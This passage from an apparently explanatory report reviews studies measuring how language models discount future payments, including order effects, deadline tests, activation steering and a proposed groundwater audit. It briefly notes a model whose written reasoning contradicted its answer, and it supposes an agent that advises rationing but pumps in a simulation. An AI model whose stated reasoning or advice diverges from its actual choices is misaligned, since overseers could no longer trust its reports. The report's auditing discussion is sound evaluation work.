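Written reasoning had opposite effects on the two models. It made the 4B model refuse to wait on most questions, whatever the later sum. For example, the model took $31 today over $620 in a week, and had cited inflation as a reason not to wait when the same question offered a smaller later sum. The 8B model had more switching amounts with reasoning than without. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told it to answer as a heroin user in treatment, it reasoned about recovery and self-control and chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, although the real heroin users in the original study were less willing to wait than other people. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 at once.

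Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switching amount as extreme impatience, but a model that would wait even for no extra money has no switching amount either. A model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to its choice. The 4B model once wrote that it preferred $14 today and then answered "later".

In *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a different irregularity. They varied the delay and the percentage premium for waiting, then fitted a surface showing how often a model chose to wait. Any exponential or hyperbolic discounter needs a larger premium for a longer delay, but Qwen3-4B needed a smaller one, as if a person demanded 10 per cent extra to wait a month and only 5 per cent to wait a year. A researcher could still calculate a γ from each answer, but no single discount curve would fit them all. Qwen3-8B required larger premiums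 for longer delays, though it discounted only weakly over short ones.

Tak and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. They found that this mode made choices more consistent with the standard axioms of rational choice across several model families. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead asked models running without that mode to reason briefly, which may be why the reasoning helped so little.

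### Payments that arrive after the deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a stated deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts stated a time horizon within which the benefit had to arrive. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so the right answer doesn't depend on how patient the model is. Each model answered 960 versions of the question, which differed in horizon, later sum, framing, labels and option order.

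| | Chose the ten-year payment: no deadline | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Same choice with the order reversed (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 96% | 47% | 50% | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% | 98% |

The main model's figures of 47 to 53 per cent come almost entirely from the order of the options, not from indecision. With these deadlines, the model nearly always chose whichever payment was listed first. Qwen3-4B, an older related model, was less sensitive to order but usually chose money that would arrive too late. The two models are the same size and differ in their later training, so an auditor needs to test the exact version that an agent will use.

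Several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the payment that would arrive in time in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models follow a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early payment", because their choices flip abruptly at ten years. But correct reasoning would produce the same flip, since the later payment arrives in exactly ten years. Moving that payment to year three would distinguish the two explanations. With a five-year deadline, a model that reasons correctly would then take the later payment, while one that follows the ten-year rule would still take the early one.

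The prompts without a deadline are a better measure of patience, but still a rough one. Someone who treats dollars as units of welfare prefers $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months if their yearly γ is above about 0.84. A model that always waits could therefore have a γ of 0.85 or 0.999. The order of the options also distorts the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 55 per cent of the time overall, but 94 per cent when it was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first.

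### Frontier models choosing for a user

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) found more orderly preferences in larger models. In a version updated in February 2026, the researchers asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the later sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half the repetitions. They then found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

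The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 4.9 per cent for GPT-5, 5.3 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 11.3 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Fish and colleagues also gave each model a reliability score. A model would score 1 if it always switched at the sum its fitted rate implied, and 0.5 if it always picked the first option. All but one of the models scored at least 0.8, and newer models tended to score higher.

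Adding one of 36 names for the user did not significantly change the results of the six models checked, though a name is a much smaller change than a new framing or a different task. The contrast with the Kirby results shows how much the task matters. A k of 0.0016 implies that a Claude model would choose $100 today over any amount below about $158 in a year. For the Claude models that Fish and colleagues tested, that threshold was only about $105 to $112. In the typical Kirby question, a model with a yearly rate of 5 per cent would wait for the $85, but one with a k of 0.0016 would take the $80.

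It is also unclear whether a constant γ fits these models. Fish and colleagues say an earlier test by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) suggests that language models may discount hyperbolically. In Fish and colleagues' own results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview discounted especially steeply over one month, which they think could reflect an expected cost of arranging the later payment. A fixed cost of $1 on $100 adds about 12 percentage points to the yearly rate over one month but only about 0.2 over five years, so it can make an exponential discounter look hyperbolic.

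### Shifting time preference with prompts and steering

A model's usual answers matter less if a sentence in the prompt can change them. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the Manipulability of Time Orientation, the difference in a model's revealed time preference between future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt was future-oriented, but only partly adapted their choices to people with different identities or from different places.

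Whether a model's time preference should be manipulable depends on the model's job. A financial assistant should adapt to a client who needs money this week, but a governing agent should not give future welfare less weight because a minister wrote an urgent memo. Fish and colleagues' results suggest that a designer can at least state the rate explicitly. When told which interest rate the user wanted, the models they tested chose correctly in at least 94 per cent of cases.

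Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to shift the main model's time preference by changing its activations, the lists of numbers that its successive layers produce as it processes text. They averaged the activations for 300 long-term answers and subtracted the average for 300 matching short-term answers to get a "steering vector". Adding this vector to the activations while the model runs should shift its preference towards the long term, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

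At the best setting, steering raised the odds of long-term over short-term answers by a factor of about 3.4. This figure comes from the average probability of each word or part of a word in 20 pairs of prepared answers, so it does not mean that the model would choose the long-term option 3.4 times as often. Replies to 13 open questions mentioned resilience and shared purpose more often when the model was steered towards the long term, and deadlines more often when it was steered towards the short term. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored these replies from −10 to +10. The largest average shifts were 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 towards the short term.

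Nobody checked those scores against human ratings, and the scoring instructions included looking for words about time, so steering may have changed the model's vocabulary more than its priorities. Steering slightly harder made the text incoherent. Neither measure converts into a discount factor, so an engineer could not use this method to raise a model's γ from 0.95 to 0.99.

Detecting time orientation also proved easier than changing it. At layer 26, a simple classifier distinguished long-term from short-term answers with 99.2 per cent accuracy, but steering had little effect there and worked best at layers 19 to 22. The researchers supplied the answers, so the classifier's accuracy shows that the model represents the difference between them, but not which one the model would choose.

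### From hypothetical money to welfare

The interest rates that Fish and colleagues found correspond to yearly discount factors between about 0.89 and 0.96. All are below 0.966, the switch point for the groundwater, but they are discount factors for money, so an auditor cannot conclude from them that these models would drain the aquifer. If a savings account pays 4 per cent, a model that gives sound financial advice will choose $100 now over $103 in a year, whatever weight it would give to people's later welfare.

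The tests also differ in whose preference they measure. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to play a person, while Fish and colleagues asked them to choose for a user. Mazyaki and colleagues report that the models which reasoned correctly about time orientation adopted a future orientation for themselves as AI decision-makers. None of these roles closely resembles that of a governing agent, which would choose for a whole society.

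Fish and colleagues say it is an open question how far their implied interest rates apply in other contexts. A single question about money also leaves out most of what happens in a long task. An agent that always chooses the larger, later payment when asked may still neglect maintenance because it has lost track of an earlier plan or because its training rewarded quick results.

A designer could measure the relevant preference more closely by stating outcomes as welfare. In the groundwater case, the switch point is the γ whose half-life equals the life of the aquifer, so the designer can vary the aquifer's life and see when the model's advice changes. If the model recommends rationing when the water would last 50 years and pumping when it would last 60, its answers imply a yearly γ between about 0.986 and 0.989. The prompt should say that the forecasts are certain and that the figures already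 account for people's wealth, since otherwise the model may also discount for risk or growth.

The designer should then test the same decision in a simulation where the agent sets the pumping rate each month and has to carry out its own plan. If the agent recommends rationing when asked but pumps during the simulation, the γ inferred from its advice is a poor predictor of how it will act.
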